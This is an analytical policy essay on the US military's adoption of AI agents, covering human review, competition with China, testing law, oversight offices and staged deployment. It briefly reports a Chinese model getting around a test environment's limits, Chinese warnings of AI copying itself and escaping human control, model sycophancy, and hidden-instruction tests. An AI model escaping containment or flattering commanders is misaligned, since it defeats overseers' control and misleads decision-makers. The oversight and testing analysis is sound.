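Supporters of agents can fairly reply that staffs make serious mistakes without any AI. In the Air Force's DASH trials, fewer than half of the human crews' options were sound. People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own judgement.

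Knowing that a human reviewer catches some errors and misses others is therefore not enough to tell whether the reviewer improves the overall result. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only six that it missed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If targeting worked the same way, human approval would add a lot of delay and very little safety.

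Automated checking probably doesn't work the same way for military targets. Software can recognise a dangerous command from its text, but whether a building is still a command post depends on facts that may not be in the software's records. An analyst who knows the town or can request a new image has an advantage there. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

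A command could test this on old cases where investigators have since established the facts. One group of officers would work without the agent, a second would approve or reject the agent's list, and a third would write its own list before seeing the agent's. Testers would also score the agent's unchecked list. Every group would have the same time limit, and testers would count the wrong targets approved and the real threats missed. If the officers who approve the agent's list do no better than the agent alone, their approval is not improving the results. If they do worse than the officers without the agent, the command should not use the agent for this job. The third group's results would show whether forming an independent view first is worth the extra time.

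The trial would have to run at a wartime pace. A dozen well-spaced cases would overstate how well reviewers catch errors, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands once they had seen 50 requests. An officer with 5,000 targets a day to approve would reach 50 requests in about 14 minutes.

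## What delay costs when rivals keep going

Since tests and human reviewers both miss errors, a cautious command might keep an agent out of service until it has better safeguards. Hegseth objects that an adversary would use the time to get ahead. That could mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A country at war could lose lives or territory because its forces lack an agent that would help them now. To support this claim, advocates of speed would need to show that units with agents do better in combat than similar units without them. A country at peace could fall behind over several years, until its rival could defeat it. That claim requires evidence of the rival's progress and a reason to think that a few months' delay would still matter when war came. A military could also miss the lessons that come from using agents, but this matters only if units learn from use and couldn't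 learn the same things in exercises.

### When a war is already under way

Ukraine provides the best case for speed. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system and now takes as little as two weeks, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Steckler, 2026). A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." The study also cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. On that estimate, delaying the technology for another year of testing would mean a year in which far fewer Ukrainian drones reached their targets.

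But these are cheap drones with human pilots, and the crew usually knows when one has failed. If an agent recommends the wrong building and nobody notices the mistake, soldiers won't know to stop using it.

War makes delays in fielding equipment more harmful, but rushed equipment can still fail, and the American military has experienced both problems. In Iraq and Afghanistan, troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. In Vietnam, the military rushed out the M-16 rifle, which was highly prone to failure. In the Second World War, it rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to the enemy.

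The war with Iran is the closest case to the military use of agentic AI. Steckler accepts that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes, but argues that this has brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. Without the software, Central Command would presumably have struck fewer targets each day, but nobody has shown publicly what harm, if any, that would have done to its campaign.

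### What China is building

The long-term competition is mainly with China. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to forecast political events, support targeting and help commanders plan. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the requests gave suppliers only three to six months.

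Those deadlines suggest an army that experiments quickly. However, most of the budgets were small, and the requests don't show which products worked or entered service. They also predate most of today's agents.

More recent announcements come closer to agentic AI. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes a language model that plans the analysis of satellite images and assigns the work to agents with specialised tools. In August, China unveiled software that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources for mass air strikes, according to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose models are strong at agentic tasks and free to download, so a lack of good models is not the obstacle.

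Turning such models into dependable military systems is harder. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. The Chinese writers complained of too little real-world data and of officers who did not understand AI well enough. They worried about false output, hidden backdoors and "information cocoons", in which commanders overlook anything the software doesn't show them. The study found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up command decisions or coordinate several agents, with no concrete applications or published results.

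The PLA may also be feeding its software bad information. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes how purges have reduced the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, from seven members to two. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and an AI system that relies on their reports would give commanders a false picture. Lim expects less trouble for systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines.

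Lim's argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives, not on any known failure of Chinese software. The PLA's official newspaper discusses fabricated data and the quality of training data, but Lim found no article connecting either to the purges, possibly because editors could not print one.

The public record shows serious intent and a lot of experimentation by China. It doesn't show that China has agents in its command posts that would give it a decisive lead if the United States paused for a few months. It doesn't rule this out either, because a military would probably hide its best systems. Advocates of speed may know more from secret intelligence, but there is little public evidence that China will soon take the lead.

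The two countries' plans also affect each other. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted more PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI. If Chinese commanders respond to each American launch by demanding their own version, American speed is creating some of the rivalry that Hegseth cites as a reason for it. Still, the PLA had been pursuing military AI for years before Hegseth's strategy, so an American pause probably wouldn't stop it.

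### Beijing's own warnings

Chinese officials have warned repeatedly that people could lose control of AI. A 2024 safety framework, released under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator, said that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on agents, which say that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". The September version of the framework warns that AI's development is accelerating itself and could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when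 Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

These rules come from civilian authorities, so they are weak evidence of what the PLA does. The RAND researchers found that PLA writers were concerned about ordinary errors but paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation. In June 2026, the PLA's newspaper called models' tendency to agree with their users a "severe threat", according to the South China Morning Post. A model with this tendency may give a commander who wants to attack a plan that makes attacking look better than it is.

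The newspaper also insists that human commanders must make the final decision. Lim counted 45 articles that said so in 2018 and 153 in 2025, but the total number of articles about AI and command also roughly tripled, so the emphasis has hardly changed. Because the military leadership runs the newspaper, its articles can establish the official position but not how carefully a tired officer checks a list of targets.

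China has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold it back. Its government can hold this view and still believe that AI is dangerous.

Chinese developers also face some of the same technical problems as American ones. In August, Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment built by Britain's AI Security Institute. A rival that fields agents without solving such problems gets the agents' faults as well as their speed, and might do itself more harm than good. The faster military may therefore not always gain, though it would be reckless to count on the PLA's agents failing.

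### Broad use matters more than early use

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the outcome of military competition depends more on how widely a force integrates a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. An advanced planning agent in one headquarters will do little for a force whose other headquarters don't trust it, can't connect it to their data or have never practised with it.

Steckler's study attributes the slow pace of broad integration to eight barriers: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and the time people need to approve actions. It uses drones as its main example and draws on interviews and Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer. A major war would quickly weaken political resistance and speed up paperwork, and officers would abandon old habits once they saw the consequences of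 keeping them. But war would not instantly produce missing components, trained operators or new ways of fighting.

Agents could spread faster than drones because software needs fewer factories. They would still need training, connections to other systems and officers willing to use them. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Good test results might have given the captain enough reason to trust the update, which had already reached the fleet.

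A short delay for testing is less likely to decide a long competition if agents take years to spread throughout a military. If that takes five years, ten weeks of testing is about 4% of the time, and staff can use those weeks to prepare data and train people. Repeated tests would take longer, especially if every new model had to wait for one.

Steckler's evidence also supports part of the case for speed. Integration takes years, so a military that waits until war breaks out to begin may be too late. Officials should therefore be careful about what a pause covers. A command that holds back an agent's target recommendations can still clean up its databases, train its staff and use the agent in exercises.

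### Does use produce learning?

The Army has sometimes learned a great deal from using drones and sometimes very little. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired drones with Apache helicopters and kept changing its equipment and methods. According to the retired colonel who commanded the aviation brigade involved, mission success rose from 80% when the aircraft worked alone to as much as 95% when they worked together.

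From 2014 the Army tried the idea again with the Shadow, an ageing drone that could not keep up with the helicopters. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. Yet the Army kept the programme going until 2025, because it rewarded persistence and gave junior leaders few ways to report that the programme was failing. Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to pairing Shadows with helicopters.

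Individual crews therefore learned over a decade of use that the Shadow didn't work, but the Army was slow to act on what they knew. The same could happen with AI agents if headquarters report how many agents they have built and how often staff use them, but not how often the agents fail. To show that a pause would sacrifice learning, a command would need to identify specific faults that users found, the repairs that followed, and the resulting improvements.

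Exercises can provide some of that learning, but they can't fully reproduce an enemy who adapts, so a force in combat will learn things that other forces cannot. China has the same problem, since the PLA has had very little combat. The RAND researchers suggest that the PLA could best fill its data gaps by using AI in exercises or combat.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule can show when delay is worth its cost. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Delay pays when

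*p × L > b × w*

Testing an agent before fielding it is better than fielding it untested if the delay, *w*, is less than *pL/b* weeks. Here *p* is the chance that testing finds and fixes a grave fault, *L* is the loss this avoids, and *b* is the benefit lost for each week of delay.

Suppose a logistics assistant saves a command 200 staff hours a week. Testing has a 20% chance of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise take 3,000 staff hours to put right. Testing would therefore save 600 hours on average, as much as the assistant saves in three weeks. A ten-week delay would lose the command 2,000 hours, so it should run a shorter test or start using the assistant now.

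For an agent that recommends targets during a war, lives are a better measure. If a grave fault would cause one mistaken strike that kills 150 people, about the toll at Minab, and testing has a 10% chance of preventing it, testing saves 15 lives on average. But once in use, the agent might save lives each week by spotting attacks that the staff would miss.

| | Logistics assistant | Targeting agent that saves many lives | Targeting agent that saves few lives |
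|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testing finds and fixes a grave fault | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Loss avoided | 3,000 hours | 150 lives | 150 lives |
| Benefit forgone per week | 200 hours | 5 lives | 0.5 lives |
| Break-even delay | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 30 weeks |

The two targeting agents carry the same risk, but one can justify ten times as long a delay because it does much less good while it works. A long delay therefore needs more justification than a terrible possible error, and it can still be justified when there is a rival. The rival affects the calculation mainly through *b*, because an agent is worth more against an enemy whose own agents are effective. Advocates of speed are in effect claiming that *b* is high or soon will be, and they should try to measure it.

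The chance *p* is the product of three chances: that a grave fault exists, that testers find it and that developers can fix it. If these are 50%, 40% and 50%, *p* is 10%. If the testing team has no staff or no access to the agent, *p* is zero. A pause without testing therefore fails the rule, however dangerous the agent is, because the delay has drawbacks and no benefit.

The loss *L* depends on how long a fault would stay hidden. Staff would probably notice within days that a logistics assistant was sending fuel to the wrong port. A targeting fault might cause a second strike before anyone understood the first, which would double the loss and the break-even delay. The command could also test the agent while using it, which would keep the weekly benefit but risk a mistaken strike before the tests were finished. Only the harm expected during those weeks would then count in favour of waiting.

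The command can also reduce the harm from delay. If it withholds an agent's target recommendations but still uses the agent's warnings of incoming attacks, it may keep most of the benefit. In the middle column, if the warnings alone saved four of the five lives each week, the break-even delay would rise from three weeks to 15.

Before a war, the calculation favours more testing. A ten-week delay can cause deaths only if war begins during it or soon afterwards, before staff have learned to use the agent. An undiscovered fault can kill people whenever war begins, so if a command will use the agent for 100 weeks, the fault could matter in ten times as many weeks as the delay. Fear of a future war with China is therefore a good reason to pay for testers now rather than skip their work.

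The rule treats all lives as equal, which some commanders would reject, and it handles very unlikely disasters badly. Even a tiny chance that an agent would help start a nuclear war could outweigh everything else in the calculation, although nobody would know what probability to assign it.

### Could rivals hold back together?

A state would lose less by delaying if its rivals delayed too. The main talks cover autonomous weapons, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had used a UN committee to call for negotiations.

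The mandate is weaker than most governments wanted. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that a majority supported binding rules but that the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Decisions require consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributes years of stalemate to that requirement. Even a binding agreement would probably not cover advisory agents such as Agent Network.

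Governments have discussed broader uses at a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, about a third of the governments present endorsed the non-binding declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that acting at AI's tempo brings more advantage than following slow-moving international norms, and would instead build legal and ethical limits into the software and the command process. That could restrain one military, but its rivals would have no assurance that the limits were there.

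The United States and China have found more agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This political statement doesn't provide for inspections and covers only the final decision. Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese interest in AI for the wider system of nuclear command, control and communications, where software could shape what leaders believe is happening. But both governments have a strong reason to keep the promise even without inspections, since neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

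Limits on other military agents would be much harder to verify. Satellite images can reveal how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an agent has permission to send orders. Inspectors could confirm what the software did when they examined it, but an engineer could change its permissions after they left. The same model might draft supply plans in one office and rank targets in another. Even if inspectors confirmed that the software required an officer's approval, they wouldn't know whether officers read what they were approving.

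Inspection would also expose secrets. Chatham House argues that China can't accept outside access to its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. An American official deciding whether to delay an agent should therefore assume for now that China won't delay its own in return.

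Probasco and her co-authors likewise think that binding commitments between the two countries are unlikely, but that talks could help establish norms and minimum technical standards for decision-support systems. Governments could check whether some useful promises were kept without inspecting each other's software. In the earlier example of two navies whose agents react to each other, the governments could agree that officers would speak on a direct line before dispersing missile launchers or sending more ships into the strait. Each would know whether the other had called before its ships moved.

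## Who can require tests, waive them or stop a system

Delaying an agent's deployment is worthwhile only if someone tests it in the meantime and someone else can act on a bad result. In the United States, these powers belong to many people, from members of Congress to the officer in charge of a headquarters.

| Who | What they can demand | What they can waive | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
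| Congress | Tests, reports and budget requests, by law | Its own laws, by amending them | Any programme, by refusing money |
| Secretary of Defense | Any test | Department policy, but not laws | Any system in the department |
| Barrier Removal Board | Nothing in its public mandate | Requirements that no statute imposes | Nothing in its public mandate |
| Operational test office | Adequate operational tests of the programmes it oversees | Very little | Nothing directly, but it reports to the Secretary and Congress |
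| Chief digital and AI office | Data, benchmarks and progress reports | Its own guidance | Projects it runs itself |
| Network authorizing official | Evidence of security | Some security measures, by accepting the risk | Use of the system on that official's network |
| Programme manager | Tests and data that the contract provides for | Tests that only the programme's own plan requires | Acceptance of a product or update |
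| Commander | Local trials and rules | Local rules | Use within the command |

### A law about production

Congress's firmest rule is in the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. A major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until it has completed an initial operational test. The Pentagon cannot remove this requirement by changing its own policy.

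The law also limits what counts as an operational test and who may take part. According to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, §4171*, a test based only on simulation, computer models or documents does not count. Contractor employees who worked on the system may not run the test. Companies that helped develop the system generally cannot advise on the testing unless a written waiver ensures that they will be impartial.

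Almost none of this applies to the planning assistant. It isn't a weapon system, and a command that rents a model has no first batch to test. GenAI.mil, for example, became available to 3 million people without any manufacturing. The usual way of buying software also keeps it out of the law's main category, major defence programmes. Software bought through the U.S. Code's faster route, called the software pathway, falls into that category only if the Pentagon's acquisition chief or a military service's acquisition executive specifically designates it. Guidance in *Software Acquisition*, from DAU, the Pentagon's university for buying staff, steers software programmes onto this pathway.

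So the law on testing before full production will hardly ever apply to an agent bought as a commercial service. An official could designate Agent Network a major programme, but would then have to decide what "production" means for software that can gain 10,000 users in an afternoon.

Other laws require less. The Pentagon's procedures for the software pathway must cover the role of developmental and operational testing, so officials must plan for tests, but the requirement does not make fielding depend on the results. Congress also created the middle tier of acquisition, a quick route for prototypes and products that are nearly ready. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* requires the tier's prototyping route to include a process for evaluating prototypes in an operational environment. An agent bought that way would get some kind of realistic trial, though the law lets the Pentagon decide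 how demanding to make it.

### What the board can waive

Most other duties to test an agent come from Pentagon policy, which the Barrier Removal Board can waive. In a January Department of War memo, Hegseth told the research chief, Emil Michael, to set up the board and have it meet monthly. Air University attributes this waiver power to a "SWAT team" in Michael's office, which can take obstacles to the deputy secretary.

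| Duty | Source | Can the board waive it? | Does it cover the planning assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test before full production | Statute | No | Almost certainly not |
| Survivability test before full production | Statute | No | No |
| Evaluation of middle-tier prototypes | Statute | No | Only if the Pentagon buys it that way |
| Testing on the software pathway | Statute, with the details in policy | The details | Yes, if the Pentagon buys it that way |
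| Tests and reviews of autonomous weapons | Department directive | Probably | No |
| Authorization to operate | Department policy, backed by security laws | Parts of it | Yes, for security |
| Responsible AI tenets | Department memo | There is little to waive | Yes, as guidance |
| Assurance under NSPM-11 | Presidential memorandum | Presumably not | Yes |

The public memo does not instruct the board to consult testers, publish its waivers or record the evidence for them. Michael, who oversees the board, also oversees the office that leads the pace-setting projects and receives monthly progress reports on them. A test might therefore delay his own projects.

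This conflict of interest doesn't show that the board has misused its power. Many waivers may be harmless, such as those that let a team skip a duplicate form. But if outsiders can't see the waivers, they can't tell whether the board has waived paperwork or a targeting test. Even a short public list, with secret details removed, would help Congress tell the difference.

### When advice becomes a weapon

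Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, so whether it covers an agent depends on what the agent is connected to. If the agent from the clinic example shows a commander three buildings and the commander picks one, the agent has only given advice, and the directive does not apply to it. If the commander then sends the coordinates to a guided missile, the directive's rules on semi-autonomous weapons may cover the missile, but they don't cover the software that suggested the building.

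Now suppose an engineer connects the agent to an armed drone, which attacks the agent's first choice unless an officer objects within 30 seconds. Together, the agent and the drone can select and engage a target without further human action. The directive should therefore apply to the combination, even though an officer can stop the attack and the agent's model, memory and mistakes may be the same as before.

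The directive treats an agent as advisory if a person approves the final action, regardless of how much effort went into the decision. This applies whether an officer approves a target after 17 seconds or after an hour of checking satellite images. That rule is reasonable for defining a weapon, but it is a poor basis for deciding which software needs testing.

Even for weapons, the directive lets the deputy secretary waive its senior review when there is an urgent military need. The board's mandate seems to cover the directive too, because the whole directive is department policy, but Hegseth's memo does not explain how the two powers fit together. The update the White House ordered could settle this or change which agents the directive covers.

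### Who could stop a faulty agent

Suppose an analyst at Southern Command finds that a targeting agent keeps missing records in which a place name has two spellings. The commander can stop using the agent that day without asking anyone in Washington. The Pacific and European commands can continue to use it, and may not hear about the fault for some time.

The official who authorized the agent to run on the network could withdraw that authorization. But it is a security approval, and the agent has not leaked secrets or let in an intruder, so withdrawing it because of bad target recommendations would stretch its purpose. Hegseth also wants faster "reciprocity", in which officials responsible for one network accept an authorization already granted for another. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it means fewer officials examine the agent themselves.

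The programme manager can reject the next update and press the company to repair the agent. The operational test office can warn the Secretary and Congress if the agent is among the programmes it oversees. Only the Secretary, or someone acting for the Secretary, can readily stop the agent in every command at once. The removal of Claude showed that even the Secretary's order can take months to carry out.

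The January memo gives these people reasons not to stop an agent. It required each combatant command to name at least three projects that would quickly follow the pace-setting ones. The chief digital and AI office ranks such projects by speed and impact, and the Pentagon will mainly use measures of usage and mission impact to decide which AI tools to keep funding. A commander who suspends an agent therefore lowers its usage and weakens the case for funding it. These measures help the Pentagon drop tools that nobody uses, but they could also discourage people from switching off a popular tool that makes serious mistakes.

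The memo also says the Pentagon will review funding for exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. A command that wants its staff to practise working without agents, so that it can withdraw one safely, might have to justify the exercise's funding.

The chief digital and AI office has to promote AI and oversee its responsible use. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary before the office moved under the research chief, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, told Federal News Network that the move sends "strong signals" that AI is a priority. It probably does, but it also puts the office in a weaker position to tell the research chief that a project isn't ready.

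### The cut to the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The military services run most operational tests, while the office sets policy, judges whether the tests of major programmes are good enough, and reports to the Secretary and Congress. It cannot cancel a weapon, so its influence depends on having enough experts to write reports that others take seriously.

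On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered a large cut to the Pentagon's testing office. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The Pentagon expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

The office then had 94 staff, 82 civilian and 12 military. Later figures are not directly comparable because they count authorized civilian posts, filled or not. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, those posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by September 2025. The office still had 45 in January 2026, 64% fewer than the original 126.

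Some teams lost far more posts than others. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists nine posts for cyber assessment in January, one fewer than before the cut, while the land warfare team had gone from 19 posts to five. The reorganisation also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would have been a natural place for work on agents.

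Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. The Pentagon stopped work on a support contract, which disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office had also lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general in disputes with a military service.

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cut does not explain the whole drop. The office's limited oversight of middle-tier efforts is more worrying for AI. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational tests.

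GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's work, but that the cut had increased the risk of undocumented faults reaching troops. It did not identify a weapon in which this had happened, but that is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer experts is less likely to find such a case.

Outsiders can now see less of the office's work too. Its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter from members of the House and Senate armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the staff cut. In June, a year after losing most of its posts, the office was still working out how many people it needed.

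### Ten AI projects

GAO's review of responsible AI, published on 14 October 2026, is the broadest recent public look at how the Pentagon oversees AI. GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, according to the NPR story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, published by KJZZ. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

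The four projects that had not identified risks could be more worrying than the six that had, because a team that identifies risks may simply be doing its job. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know who would monitor the system later. But an agent that changes in use needs that monitoring, and a team that waits until after fielding to arrange it may find that it has no access to the logs.

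The tenets date from a 2021 memo that calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that its staff should follow the tenets, but they were not a "department instruction". An official may therefore be able to ignore them without breaking a rule or needing a waiver. Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps towards the tenets.

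Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, gives further details from the full report. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. The Marine Corps responded that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data or algorithms.

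The survey cannot show how common these problems are across the department, which reported 378 AI uses in February 2026. By July, staff had built more than 100,000 custom agents, so most of them evidently are not listed separately in the department's count.

The central team is also very small. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts in the Responsible AI Division, part of the chief digital and AI office, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

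A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four of the organisations said they had problems during that period that more collaboration could have eased. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they must meet.

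GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication. The officials' earlier statement that they probably wouldn't fill the posts is a stronger reason to doubt that the Pentagon will follow through on staffing, particularly since it could say it had "addressed" the needs without hiring anyone.

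### What Congress has changed

The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, responded to the cut in the test office. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request "sufficient" money each year for the office to carry out its legal duties and pay for outside research support. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. However, people can disagree about what is "sufficient", and the section governs only what the Secretary requests and does not restore a particular number of posts.

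The act also provided for the AI evaluation team and the testing sandbox that Kane and Chaudhry found overdue in August. These could help with agents more directly than section 904, because they can test software that the test office doesn't oversee. But neither requires an agent to pass a test before a command uses it.

In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress also told the test office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its work. The report had not arrived by May. Congress can withhold money when a report is late, but that penalty is poorly suited to the test office because its main problem is a lack of money.

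In mid-October the fiscal 2027 defence act was still in draft in both chambers. If the provisions on releasing the Minab report become law, the public could learn more about AI's role in targeting from them than from any test rules so far.

GAO has suggested other changes that Congress could make through that act or a later one. In June it asked lawmakers to consider whether the test office needs an explicit duty to oversee middle-tier programmes, and whether it should have its own store of test data instead of one that a contractor manages. In October it urged Congress to consider requiring the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations. The Pentagon would have to specify which organisations handle which parts of AI collaboration, and assign someone to identify its AI workforce by a deadline, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

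Both changes would help the analyst in the earlier example, who needs to know whom to call about a faulty agent. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, had already complained in September that the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI could be outpacing its oversight. Reed has also called on Congress to set clearer rules for military AI. None of this closes the gap in the production law. To close it, Congress would have to make a test compulsory at a defined point other than production, such as an agent's first use in real targeting.

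### Do looser rules raise the cost?

In their August letter, the lawmakers called the cut to the test office "costly and reckless" and wrote that it put taxpayers' money, national security and service members' lives at risk. They also asked what analysis supported the promised savings of $300 million a year. A fault that testers miss can be expensive, because developers can repair it cheaply in a prototype but may have to repair every copy and retrain every user after fielding. That expense is likely to be greatest for aircraft and ships. It is often smaller for software, since a company can sometimes correct every copy overnight, although a correction cannot undo deaths from an earlier mistaken strike.

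Hegseth acknowledges a trade-off. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, two months before the January memo made a similar case for AI. Michael has said that the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Both men have a fair complaint when authorizations take two years.

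GAO's work supports part of that complaint. In December 2025 it found that the Pentagon's test policies did not consistently follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated short rounds. GAO made 13 recommendations and reported that the Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. The lawmakers wrote in August that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them. An official who wanted faster fielding could have started with these recommendations, because testers who join a project early can find faults before they cause delays.

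The cut to the test office did much less to remove the delays that software developers complain about, because security officials, not the test office, grant authorizations to operate, and the production law rarely covered commercial software. The smaller test office mostly means that fewer people can tell users what the agents get wrong, whereas a faster security process would probably get agents to users much sooner.

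The case for the Barrier Removal Board is stronger, because it can at least act on the authorization process. It could waive a duplicate security review for an agent that drafts contracts and decline to waive an accuracy test for one that proposes targets. Hegseth's memo permits the board to make this distinction but does not require it.

A careful test can delay a system that would have worked well, so Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology oversimplified a little when he told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. But some of the missing oversight would delay almost nothing. Filling the seven empty posts would not hold up any project, and making the responsible AI tools available on classified systems would let the Marines check their software where they use it.

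## How stages and pauses can be written into acquisition and testing

Even without a new law, the buyers of the planning assistant can write stages and pauses into its test plan and contract. Suppose a theatre headquarters, which runs operations across a whole region, wants the assistant to revise supply plans whenever a ship is late or a port closes, which happens about 20 times each working day. A revision counts as a serious failure if it would leave a unit short of fuel or send a ship to a closed port, or if the assistant opened a database it isn't permitted to use. These details and the thresholds below are illustrative.

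The task is deliberately modest, but it comes up about 5,000 times a year, often enough for testers to measure the assistant's failure rate.

### Five stages

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that keeps computer services running, recommends a sequence similar to the one below. Agents first work through old incidents, then investigate live ones without being able to change anything, and only then act under supervision. An agent is given wider authority based on its record at the narrower level, regardless of how capable its model is.

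| Stage | Users and tools | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the assistant back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Independent testers; copies of old databases | No serious failure in 300 past cases | A serious failure, which returns it to the developer |
| Running beside the staff | Independent testers; live databases, read-only | No serious failure in 300 live cases spread over two months | A serious failure or a change in its data sources |
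| Advice in exercises | One trained planning cell; exercise data and drafting tools | Staff plan at least as well with it as without it, catch 90 of 100 planted errors, and can finish a plan after testers switch it off | Staff miss too many errors, or an opposing team slips it a hidden instruction |
| Advice on routine live supply work | The same cell; live databases, read-only; a person sends every order | No serious failure in 3,000 revisions, and one successful day a month without it | A serious failure, a new model or a marked change in behaviour |
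| Limited actions | The same cell, then one headquarters at a time; the assistant can reserve fuel and berths up to a daily cap | Fresh evidence every 90 days to keep the permission | A breach of the cap, a failed cancellation or a missed renewal |

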